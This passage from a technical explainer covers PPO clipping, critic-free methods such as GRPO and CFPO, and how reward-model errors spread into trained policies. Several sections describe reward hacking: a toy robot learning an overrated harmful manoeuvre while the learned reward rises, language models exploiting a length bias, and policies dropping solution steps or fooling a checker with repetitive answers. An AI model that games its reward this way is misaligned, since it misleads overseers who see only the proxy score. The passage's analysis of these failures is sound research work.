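        A_t      ← δ_t + γ·λ·A_{t+1}       (V and A are 0 after an episode ends)
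        target_t ← A_t + V(s_t)
    repeat K times:
        divide the N × T steps at random into minibatches
        for each minibatch:
            ratio ← π_θ(a|s) / π_θ_old(a|s)
            L     ← mean of min(ratio·A, clip(ratio, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)
            change θ by one gradient step that raises L
            change φ by one gradient step that lowers (V(s) − target)²
```

To keep the policy exploring, some versions of PPO add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. If the policy and the critic share part of a network, training must use a weighted sum of their objectives.

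In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues trained simulated robots in rounds, each with ten passes over 2,048 timesteps of data. They point out that the first gradient step of every round is identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate, because every ratio starts at 1. Clipping can therefore have an effect only from the second gradient step on, and a version of PPO that took a single gradient step per round would never clip anything.

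### Why clip rather than constrain

Clipping is more practical than TRPO's constraint because it allows several passes over each batch of data and needs only first-order optimisation (ordinary gradient steps), so existing code needs just a few changed lines. Schulman and colleagues add that TRPO doesn't work with networks in which the policy and critic share parameters, or with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout can cause problems for PPO too, so Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, switch it off when training language models. Otherwise, random changes to the network would make the ratios differ from 1 before training had changed anything.

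Schulman and colleagues used seven simulated robot tasks to compare methods of limiting the policy update. They ran each method with three random seeds per task and one million steps per run, then rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Limit on the update | Settings | Average scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
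| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | coefficient = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The adaptive version halves the penalty coefficient when the divergence falls well below its target and doubles it when the divergence rises well above.

With these settings, limiting the update clearly helped, although the negative average score without a limit is largely due to one task, a running robot called half cheetah, on which the policy did far worse than random. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. The best clipped version scored only 0.08 higher than the best adaptive KL penalty, with only three seeds per task, and clipping at 0.3 did worse than several KL penalties.

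PPO had the best average score over the whole of training on 30 of 49 Atari games, while ACER, a more complicated method, had the best on 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER scored best on 28 games and PPO on 19. PPO learned faster on these games but did not usually end up with the better policy.

People often choose PPO because it needs little tuning, and one value of $\epsilon$ works reasonably well on many tasks, but getting a strong result can still require trying many settings. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) tried 600 combinations of eleven settings on each task to get a fair baseline.

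### What clipping does not bound

The ratio can still leave the band when the objective is clipped. In the robot example, the first gradient step on the encounter raises the ratio to 1.18, which is inside the band, so clipping doesn't affect the second step, which raises it to 1.41. The gradient then becomes zero, but the probability of passing slowly is already 0.28, above the intended maximum of 0.24. That is still much closer to the maximum than the 0.79 that ten unclipped steps would produce.

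With many samples, a ratio can also keep rising after clipping removes its own gradient. If another sample has a positive advantage for a similar action in a similar state, its gradient raises both ratios. Wang and colleagues proved that this can happen and found the conditions for it in 25 to 45 per cent of samples, depending on the task. The largest ratios were above 4 on almost all their tasks, although the upper clipping limit was 1.2.

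Even a ratio inside the band doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, because the ratio covers only the action the policy took. Suppose the robot passed slowly, and the updated policy still does so with probability 0.2, a ratio of 1. The update could also have cut the probability of squeezing past from 0.1 to 0.0001 and raised the probability of giving way by the same amount. The divergence from the old policy would then be about 0.60, roughly thirty times what Schulman and colleagues measured after one PPO update on a hopping robot. The divergence grows without limit as the probability of squeezing past approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for policies with three or more actions, and for the bell-shaped distributions that control policies usually use.

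Xie and colleagues object that this proof concerns an extreme case with a single data point. Over a large batch, the average of $|\rho - 1|$ is twice the *total variation distance*, another measure of how far two policies differ, so keeping ratios near 1 would keep the policies close on average. Engstrom and colleagues' measurements on a simulated humanoid partly support this. The largest ratio repeatedly exceeded the limit, but with well-tuned settings the average KL divergence stayed about as small as TRPO's. Tan and colleagues mention theoretical work that guarantees steady improvement for the clipped objective without a formal trust region. On average, then, a PPO policy often changes only modestly, but this depends on the learning rate, the network and the number of passes as well as on $\epsilon$. The policy can change much more than average for rare states and actions.

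### How much the implementation matters

The standard PPO code contains many details that the 2017 paper barely mentions or leaves out. Engstrom and colleagues list nine, including a gradually falling learning rate, particular starting values for the network, and rescaled rewards. To measure how much these details contribute, they trained at least 80 agents for each average below.

| Version | Clipped ratio | Extra details | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
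|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | Yes | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, core only | Yes | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | No | Best combination found | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | No | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO's details | No | Best combination found | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Without the extra details, PPO did about as well as TRPO on two tasks and moderately better on the third. Adding the details to TRPO improved it on every task, and it then did much better than standard PPO on the humanoid task. So much of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO came from the details.

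The version without clipping also did well, which seems to contradict its score of −0.39 in the 2017 comparison. Tuning probably explains the difference. Schulman and colleagues used the same learning rate for every version, but Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best rate for each one. The best rate without clipping was four to eight times smaller than for standard PPO. Smaller steps can apparently do much of what clipping does. Wang and colleagues still consider clipping essential for stability, even though it isn't a strict limit.

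Standard PPO code divides each reward by a running measure of how much returns vary, then limits the result to a fixed magnitude, usually 5 or 10. If a designer gives a rare collision a penalty hundreds of times larger than the normal spread of returns, the policy may learn from a much smaller penalty. Two PPO studies that report the same formula may therefore have trained on different rewards.

### Replacements for the clip

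Wang and colleagues suggest a *rollback*. In its simplest form, the objective slopes downwards outside the band instead of going flat, so a sample whose ratio has left the band pushes that ratio back towards it. Their final method, Truly PPO, applies a penalty only when the KL divergence is too large and the change has improved the sample's objective. They report that it learns faster than PPO and reaches higher scores.

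Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, uses a quadratic penalty for every sample:

$$L^{\text{SPO}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}\,(\rho_t - 1)^2\Big]$$

For a single sample, SPO's objective is highest at the edge of the band, which is $1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage and $1-\epsilon$ for a negative one. With an advantage of 2, a ratio of 1.5 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the slope of PPO's objective is zero, while the slope of SPO's is −3, which pushes the ratio back down.

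Xie and colleagues compared PPO and SPO on six simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. With three-layer policy networks, each method had the higher average return on three tasks. With seven layers, SPO had the higher return on all six. On one task, the added layers reduced PPO's return from 5,323 to 1,003 and SPO's from 4,911 to 4,673. The largest batch average of $|\rho - 1|$ during training never exceeded 0.2 for SPO, but ranged from 113 to 4,019 for PPO with seven layers. The average of $|\rho - 1|$ over all the actions the old policy might take can't exceed 2, so PPO's values must come from the particular recorded actions, on which the network had trained several times.

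The seven-layer networks used the same settings as the three-layer ones, so some of PPO's collapse may have come from a learning rate that was too high for the larger network. The result still shows that ratios can grow very large under PPO with its usual $\epsilon$.

Tan and colleagues kept the clip but scaled the total parameter change from each round up or down before applying it. In standard PPO, a wider clipping range allows larger changes but also makes their direction less reliable. Rescaling adjusts the size of a change without altering its direction. With 64 seeds per task, it improved performance by 5 to 10 per cent on two groups of tasks but not on a third, a set of simplified Atari games.

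### PPO for language models

Textbook descriptions often treat a whole answer as one action. In PPO implementations, each token, a word or piece of a word, is usually a separate action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The reward model still scores only the finished answer. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, used this reward for token $t$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

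$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} \text{score}(x, y) & \text{at the end-of-answer token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty term uses the policy that generated the answer. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token that has probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.1 under the base policy gets a penalty of $0.05 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.08$. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the base policy gets a small bonus. The penalties, summed over each answer and averaged over many answers, equal $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the base policy.

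This divergence differs from the one that TRPO limits. The ratio and the trust region compare the policy with its version from the start of the current round, so changes can accumulate over many rounds. If an action's probability rose by a factor of 1.2 each round, it would grow more than tenfold in 13 rounds, and Huang and colleagues' training had nearly 2,000. The per-token penalty compares the policy with a fixed base policy, so it penalises long-term drift. It does not cap the divergence, which reached about 50 and 85 in two runs with their smallest model.

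The reward model learned from complete summaries and gave meaningful scores only at the end-of-answer token. At other tokens, its output was almost always negative. Huang and colleagues therefore let the policy generate 53 tokens and cut each answer off at its first end-of-answer token. An answer without one got a fixed score of −1, which also taught the policy to finish within 53 tokens.

The critic spreads this single score over the whole answer by predicting the final outcome at each token. Huang and colleagues start the critic as a copy of the reward model to make early training more stable. Training takes a lot of memory because it has to hold three or four large models: the policy, the base policy, the reward model and the critic.

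### GRPO and other methods without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, saves memory by removing the critic. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage comes from comparing its score $R_i$ with the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

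If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their GRPO advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. A difference too small to mean anything can therefore influence training as much as a large one. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio for each token, but puts the KL penalty in the objective instead of the reward.

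A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average score of the other answers from each answer's score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The same four answers get advantages of about −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) counts PPO and GRPO among the dominant algorithms for training language models after their initial training on text. It describes GRPO as the standard choice for reasoning tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. PPO with a critic remained the usual baseline in robot simulations, where Xie and colleagues tested SPO in 2025. GRPO estimates advantages differently from PPO but keeps the clipped ratio, so it shares clipping's limitations. Training for harmlessness with GRPO also still needs a learned reward.

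The clipping-free method in that paper, CFPO, applies SPO's quadratic penalty to language models. Çağatan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, and varied the number of training passes over each batch. GRPO usually became unstable at around 8 passes and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. CFPO remained stable for more passes, but it also broke down at 16 for two of the three model sizes. The two methods were about equally accurate on a set of competition mathematics problems. On easier school problems, CFPO did worse with two of the three sizes, apparently because those models more often left answers unfinished or wrote them in the wrong language.

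Their other experiment used a learned reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It compared RLOO, which used a clipped ratio, with CFPO, which used the same advantage estimates.

| Measure | Base policy | RLOO with clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality (%) | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| The same test, corrected for answer length (%) | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
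| Following exact instructions (%) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average on six general tests | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

With clipping, answers grew longer as the reward rose, and correcting for length removed more than half of the win rate. Answer length stayed stable under CFPO, and the model kept more of its earlier abilities. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that clipping makes models more likely to exploit the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher.

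The experiment doesn't establish that clipping caused the policy to exploit length. CFPO changes the policy more slowly, and both methods used default settings that nobody had tuned for CFPO. CFPO might have started to exploit length after more training, or a lower learning rate might have prevented the clipped method from doing so. Both methods trained on the same reward model, which preferred long answers, but they differed in how far the policy had moved to exploit that preference. Çağatan and colleagues lacked the computing power to test CFPO on the largest models.

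## How a reward error reaches the policy

When a reward model overrates long answers or a risky manoeuvre, the error affects behaviour only through the critic's predictions, the advantage estimates and many small policy updates. The delivery robot's overrated action is simple enough to trace through these steps by hand.

### One overrated action, round by round

The calculation below treats each encounter as a single decision, ignores sampling noise, assumes the critic is exact, and uses made-up numbers.

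| Action | Probability | True reward | Learned reward | Advantage, learned reward | Advantage, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| Pass slowly | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Squeeze past | 0.02 | −2.0 | 1.5 | +0.80 | −2.71 |

The expected learned reward is $0.60 \times 0.8 + 0.38 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 1.5 = 0.70$, and subtracting it from each learned reward gives the advantages. The learned rewards for the two common actions are nearly correct. The reward model would correctly rank 92 per cent of random pairs of clips showing different actions, but the worst action has by far the largest advantage.

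Suppose each round of PPO multiplies the probability of squeezing past by 1.2, the upper limit of the usual clipping range, and the ratio between the other two actions' probabilities stays the same.

| Round | Probability of squeezing past | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
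| 18 | 0.53 | 1.12 | −0.71 |

The probability passes one half at round 18. At exactly one half, the true reward has fallen from 0.71 to −0.62, but the learned reward has risen from 0.70 to 1.09, so anyone watching only the learned reward would see steady improvement.

The error also affects the other actions. At round 11 the expected learned reward passes 0.8, the reward model's score for giving way. From then on giving way has a negative advantage, so PPO lowers its probability even though it is the best action and the reward model scores it almost correctly.

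### Clipping limits speed, not destination

Every step in that table stays within PPO's clipping band because PPO, as Schulman and colleagues describe it, re-centres the band on the latest policy at the start of each round. The probability of squeezing past would exceed one half at round 34 with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and at round 13 with $\epsilon = 0.3$. In each case the policy moves towards always squeezing past, which has a learned reward of 1.5 and a true reward of −2.

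*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves that a variant of clipped PPO reaches the best possible return, and that the clipping range affects only a constant in the speed of convergence. For the version that stores the policy as a table of probabilities, the proof assumes exact advantages and that every action in every state keeps appearing in the data. The neural version uses two-layer networks and fits the network to a target policy in a separate step, so it is not quite the algorithm people use in practice. The proof takes the reward as given, so if the reward comes from a faulty model, the policy converges to the optimum for that model.

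In practice, PPO may not get there. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) notes that the clipped objective doesn't generally guarantee that an update improves the policy. The clipping range is also proportional to an action's old probability, so a rare action can gain only a little in each round. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) argues that this limit can trap the policy at an inferior action when the best action starts out rare. For the delivery robot, the same limit is useful because the rare action is a bad one.

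A method that lets rare actions become likely faster also removes this protection. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses a variant of PPO that limits the absolute change in a sampled action's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. With a limit of 0.05 per round, the probability of squeezing past could rise from 0.02 to more than one half in 10 rounds instead of 18.

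A penalty on KL divergence from a fixed base policy does change the destination. The policy that maximises the learned reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times this divergence is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\, \exp\!\big(r(a)/\beta\big)$$

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits $r$ into a part that tracks what people accept and a spurious part. Both parts are inside the exponential, so weakening the penalty magnifies the spurious part very quickly. In the robot example, the best policy under the penalty squeezes past in 4 per cent of encounters when $\beta = 1$, 9 per cent when $\beta = 0.5$, 49 per cent when $\beta = 0.2$ and 97 per cent when $\beta = 0.1$.

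No value of $\beta$ lifts the robot's true reward above its starting value of 0.71. Averaged over the base policy's behaviour, the error on the rare action slightly outweighs everything the reward model gets right. If the base policy had squeezed past in 1 per cent of encounters instead of 2, a strong enough penalty would have produced a small improvement.

### Why an error on a rare action can stay harmless

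The factor of 1.2 per round is a generous assumption for a rare action. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which outputs gain probability when a policy follows the exact gradient of a proxy reward. Their policy is a softmax over a finite set of outputs. Each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its *logit*, the number that the softmax turns into a probability, is the inner product of $\phi(y)$ with the parameters $\theta$. There is a single prompt, and training is continuous, as if the learning rate were infinitely small. The logits then change as follows:

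$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle \phi(y), \theta_t\rangle = \pi_t(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi_t(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

The output's own advantage affects its logit only in proportion to the output's current probability. Suppose the robot's three actions have unit-length features with no overlap, so only the first term remains. The logit for squeezing past then rises at an initial rate of $0.02 \times 0.80 = 0.016$, while the logit for giving way rises faster, at $0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.060$, although giving way has an advantage eight times smaller.

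PPO's first gradient step in each round follows this same gradient. The rare action reaches the edge of its band only if it appears in the batch and the round includes enough further steps. With 2,048 encounters per batch, an action with probability 0.02 appears about 41 times per batch, and an action with probability 0.00001 appears in about one batch in 50.

The two calculations differ most for very rare actions. If giving way and squeezing past were the only options, a small probability $p$ of squeezing past would grow at a rate of about $1.4p^2$ under the exact gradient. If that probability started ten times smaller, squeezing past would take roughly ten times as long to become the more likely action. If the probability instead grew by a factor of 1.2 per round, it would need only about 13 extra rounds.

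The second term in the equation describes how training on one output affects others with similar features. Squeezing past probably shares more features with passing slowly than with giving way. If its feature overlap with passing slowly is 0.5, its logit changes at a rate of $0.016 + 0.5 \times 0.38 \times (-0.20) = -0.022$. The overrated action's logit falls at first because the action resembles one with a negative advantage. This effect weakens as passing slowly becomes rarer.

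Shang and colleagues turn the protection of rare outputs into a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set of outputs $\mathcal{Z}$. Train one policy on each reward, from the same starting point. The two policies stay within a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ up to time $T$ if the initial probability of the set satisfies

$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z}) \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

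Here $\Delta$ is the largest error in the set, $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted distance, not the clipping range. The proof shows that a set with little probability gains probability slowly and barely affects the gradient until it has gained some. The guarantee therefore holds even when every output contributes to the update, including those the policy would rarely sample.

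The threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is 0.2 at the start, about 0.000009 at $T = 1$ and about 0.0000000004 at $T = 2$. Any initial probability above zero eventually exceeds it, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Applying the bound to squeezing past requires halving the robot's rewards to fit the range from −1 to 1 that the theory assumes. The guarantee then runs out at about $T = 0.17$, when the logit for giving way has moved by about 0.005. The theorem is consistent with the robot example because it protects against extremely rare errors for a limited time, while the robot's error starts at 2 per cent and has many rounds in which to grow.

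### How mediocre outputs hold up training

Because gradients favour outputs that are already common, training can also settle on a mediocre output. For example, a policy might give the best answer (reward 1) a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer (reward 0.8) a probability of 0.92, and a bad answer (reward −1) a probability of 0.07. The expected reward is 0.676, so the best answer has an advantage of 0.324 and the mediocre one 0.124. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives the rate at which its logit rises, which is 0.003 for the best answer and 0.114 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's logit rises 35 times as fast, so the best answer's probability falls.

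Once nearly all the probability is on the mediocre answer, the expected reward is close to 0.8 and the gradient almost vanishes. Shang and colleagues prove that getting close to the best reward then takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, where $p$ is the best answer's initial probability. If a faulty proxy gives the mediocre answer the lowest possible score, the policy skips this stage and needs time at most on the order of $p^{-1}$, so the error makes the true reward rise faster.

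The gap between these two times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, so a mediocre output can delay training for arbitrarily long. The proven ratio between the times grows slowly, however. Ignoring constants, it scales as $p^{-1/13}$, so the bounds alone imply a tenfold difference only once $p$ falls to about one in ten trillion.

The accurate reward has the higher variance at first, so low initial variance, a known cause of slow training, doesn't explain the delay. The variance collapses later, when the policy concentrates on the mediocre output.

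The effect also depends on how similar the features of the best and mediocre outputs are. If they point in opposing directions, the mediocre output causes a longer delay and may prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one. If they are very similar, the mediocre output may need a decent score for training to find the best one.

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the answer met both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where partial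 credit taught both constraints and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The theory identifies a real risk but doesn't reliably predict which reward will work better.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful | Maximising the proxy can lead to reward hacking |
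| A bad output, initially more likely than the best one, scores above the policy's initial average but below the best | Harmful | Training stalls around the bad output |
| An output has a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Benign, unless the output is the best one | The output generally doesn't gain probability |
| A very improbable output has a wrong score | Benign for a limited time | The output hardly affects the gradient |
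| A mediocre output, initially more likely than the best one, scores too low | Beneficial | Training is less likely to stall around it |

The robot's reward model has errors in several of these categories. It scores passing slowly at 0.5 instead of 0.4, which is benign because both scores are below the average of 0.70. Its score for squeezing past has little effect while the policy very rarely takes that action, but becomes harmful once the policy takes it often enough. The same reward model could therefore be safe for one policy and dangerous for another that squeezes past slightly more often. Shang and colleagues use these categories to build measures of reward-model quality that take the policy into account.

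These results assume a softmax policy with fixed features, exact gradients and a single prompt. A real network changes its features as it learns, estimates gradients from samples, and shares parameters across prompts, so training on one prompt can make an overrated output more common on another. The theory also leaves out PPO's clipping and critic. It explains well why a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of its effect on training, but it can't predict the round at which a particular error will dominate the policy's outputs.

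Errors that affect many outputs at random behave differently from an error on one action. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO training with a noisy checker that approves correct answers at one rate and wrong answers at another. If $p$ is the total probability of wrong answers, then

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $J$ is the approval rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. A checker that approves 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$, so training is slower than with a perfect checker but still drives out wrong answers. Training makes the policy worse only if $J$ is negative. However, this model treats all wrong answers as one group. A checker that rejects most wrong answers but always approves one particular kind could have a high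 $J$ and still teach the policy to produce that kind.

### How the critic carries errors backwards

So far each encounter has been a single decision. In a longer task, an error in the reward for one action can change much earlier decisions. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the critic as both the baseline for the advantage and a source of predictions about later states, and an error in the reward affects both.

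Suppose the robot chooses between a narrow and a wide pavement one step before it meets a pedestrian. On the wide pavement, the encounter is worth 0.8 under both rewards. On the narrow pavement, the robot faces the earlier three-way decision. Choosing a pavement earns no reward, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot initially picks each pavement half the time.

| Policy on the narrow pavement | Value of choosing narrow | Value of choosing wide | Advantage of narrow |
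|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, learned reward | 0.63 | 0.72 | −0.05 |
| Squeezes past half the time, learned reward | 0.98 | 0.72 | +0.13 |
| Squeezes past half the time, true reward | −0.55 | 0.72 | −0.64 |

At first PPO correctly steers the robot towards the wide pavement. This reverses at round 11, when the critic's prediction for the narrow pavement passes 0.8, and the robot starts to seek out places where it can squeeze past. The critic accurately predicts the learned reward, so it passes the error back to the choice of pavement, even though the reward model never misjudged that choice. The robot then visits narrow pavements more often, which gives the overrated action of squeezing past more chances to appear in the data.

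This happens gradually because the critic has to adjust to a changing policy. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, notes that when the only reward comes at the end, the critic estimates the expected final reward under the policy that collected the data. Its target therefore moves whenever the policy changes. In the robot example, the predicted value of the narrow pavement rises because the robot squeezes past more often, which then makes the robot choose that pavement more often.

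With discounting, a reward error has less effect on the value of actions taken long before it. The reward model overrates squeezing past by 3.5, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ this adds about 1.2 to the value of an action ten steps earlier that always leads to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it adds about 3.2. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, so an error at the end of an answer reaches the first token undiscounted.

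### Errors that start in the critic

The critic can also introduce errors, even when the reward is correct. In generalised advantage estimation, a wrong prediction from the critic makes the advantages noisier when $\lambda = 1$, and both noisier and biased when $\lambda$ is below 1.

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. Any sound training method should have taught it to answer nearly all of them, so a failure would suggest a problem with the method. With their variant of PPO, training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ and unstable at $\lambda = 0.99$. The critic had been predicting values outside the 0-to-1 range of possible rewards, and training at $\lambda = 0.99$ became stable when they forced the predictions into that range.

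They also found that a common check on the critic, how closely it fits its training targets, can be misleading. When those targets include the critic's own earlier predictions, it can match them almost perfectly and still predict the real outcome badly. In their runs, the fit quickly became nearly perfect while the policy's training remained unstable. Training the critic directly on final rewards gave faster and steadier progress.

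Long answers make the policy depend more on the critic. When $\lambda = 0.99$, the final step has a weight of about 0.37 in the advantage of a token 100 steps before the end. For a token 1,000 steps before the end, the weight is about 0.00004, so the advantage consists almost entirely of differences between the critic's predictions. Qi and colleagues therefore raise $\lambda$ for longer answers.

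Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model can steady early training on short summaries, but it causes trouble with long reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces the problem to the reward model's training, which scores answers only at the end-of-answer token. At earlier tokens the copied critic tends to predict lower values, because the answer looks less complete. If its prediction rises by 0.02 with every token and $\lambda = 0.95$, tokens far from the end get an extra advantage of about 0.4, and tokens close to the end get much less. This favours early tokens, and answers get shorter until the model no longer reasons at length.

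The reward in that study came from a program that checked the answers, so a faulty learned reward can't explain the shortening. *VAPO* (2025) uses the same remedy of training the critic on answers from a fixed policy before the policy starts to learn.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) finds that very large rewards also make it harder for the critic to learn, and suggests that the reason is the higher variance of the returns. An occasional inflated score could therefore reinforce one bad answer and worsen the advantage estimates for other answers.

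### Small errors that add up

When the policy receives a reward at every step, small errors can accumulate. If a reward model gives the delivery robot an undeserved 0.05 for each second it stays near a pedestrian, and $\gamma = 0.99$ per second, staying indefinitely adds 5 to the discounted return, more than three times the largest score in the single-decision example. The error matters because the robot can control how long it stays. It would do no damage if every available behaviour received the same 0.05 for equally long.

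Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a similar problem in language models. They trained a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution, on human judgements of whether steps were correct. When they summed the scores in the usual way, training collapsed almost immediately. In one example, the policy wrote three preliminary thinking steps and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. The reward model reasonably gave the wrong steps negative scores. But summing the scores made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the policy learned to write thinking steps without ever solving the problem.

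Suppose an answer has three thinking steps that score +1 each and six solution steps that average −0.5. The full answer scores 0, but stopping after the thinking steps scores 3. The policy can therefore learn to leave out the solution, even if none of the step scores is badly wrong.

Cheng and colleagues instead valued each answer by its lowest-scoring step, so adding a good step could not make up for a bad one. Training on process rewards this way reached about the same reasoning performance as training on checked final answers, with 30 per cent as many training steps. They also observed policies that shortened their solutions to one step or none, so how the scores were combined was not the only problem.

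Errors can also take effect suddenly. In the same study, a checker accepted some long, highly repetitive answers as correct. These answers contained many tokens, all of which received the wrong signal, and training collapsed within five gradient steps.

### Noise that normalisation enlarges

Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. For the robot, the advantages under the learned reward initially have a standard deviation of 0.18, so the advantage of 0.80 for squeezing past becomes 4.3. The division scales all the advantages equally, which is harmless when they reflect real differences.

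Normalising advantages causes problems when the real differences between them are small. As a policy gets close to the best it can do, its advantages should shrink towards zero, and so should its updates. Dividing by the shrinking standard deviation keeps the updates large, even if only estimation error remains. Subtracting the average can also turn a small positive advantage negative. When Qi and colleagues stopped normalising, their model did about as well on the training problems and better on unseen ones.

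Normalisation can cause similar harm at the start of training. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that it worsened the performance of simulated navigation robots. Results improved for one type of network when the divisor could not fall below 1, which suggests that dividing by very small numbers had caused much of the harm. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that normalisation improved PPO on some simulated robot tasks and made it worse on others.

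GRPO normalises rewards within each group of answers to a prompt, which includes dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a learned reward as the answer's real quality plus random noise. It found that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and continuous, but made little difference when a program could mark answers as right or wrong. *Part I* (2025), on reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that the division can cause trouble even with checked answers when nearly all the answers in a group are correct or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then tiny.

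Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but leaves the ratio of noise to real differences within a group unchanged. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on every prompt. On one prompt the answers differ in real quality by a standard deviation of 1, and on another they are equally good. Without the division, the advantages on the second prompt are typically about 29 per cent as large as those on the first. With it, the two prompts count equally, even though the reward differences on the second are all noise. This can happen when the model already refuses a prompt every time in nearly the same words. Training on that prompt would reward whichever refusal the reward model happened to overrate.

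## How to test a reward model before training on it

Training a policy with PPO is expensive, so developers usually test the reward model first on a fixed set of comparisons. The standard measure is *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order:

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(r) = \Pr_{(y,\,y')\sim D}\big[\,\mathrm{sign}(r(y)-r(y')) = \mathrm{sign}(R(y)-R(y'))\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward, $R$ is the true reward and $D$ is the distribution of test pairs. The test doesn't require knowing $R$, because a person's choice between two answers shows which has the higher true reward. The test is also fast. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts and takes about eight minutes to run on an average reward model with 8 billion parameters.

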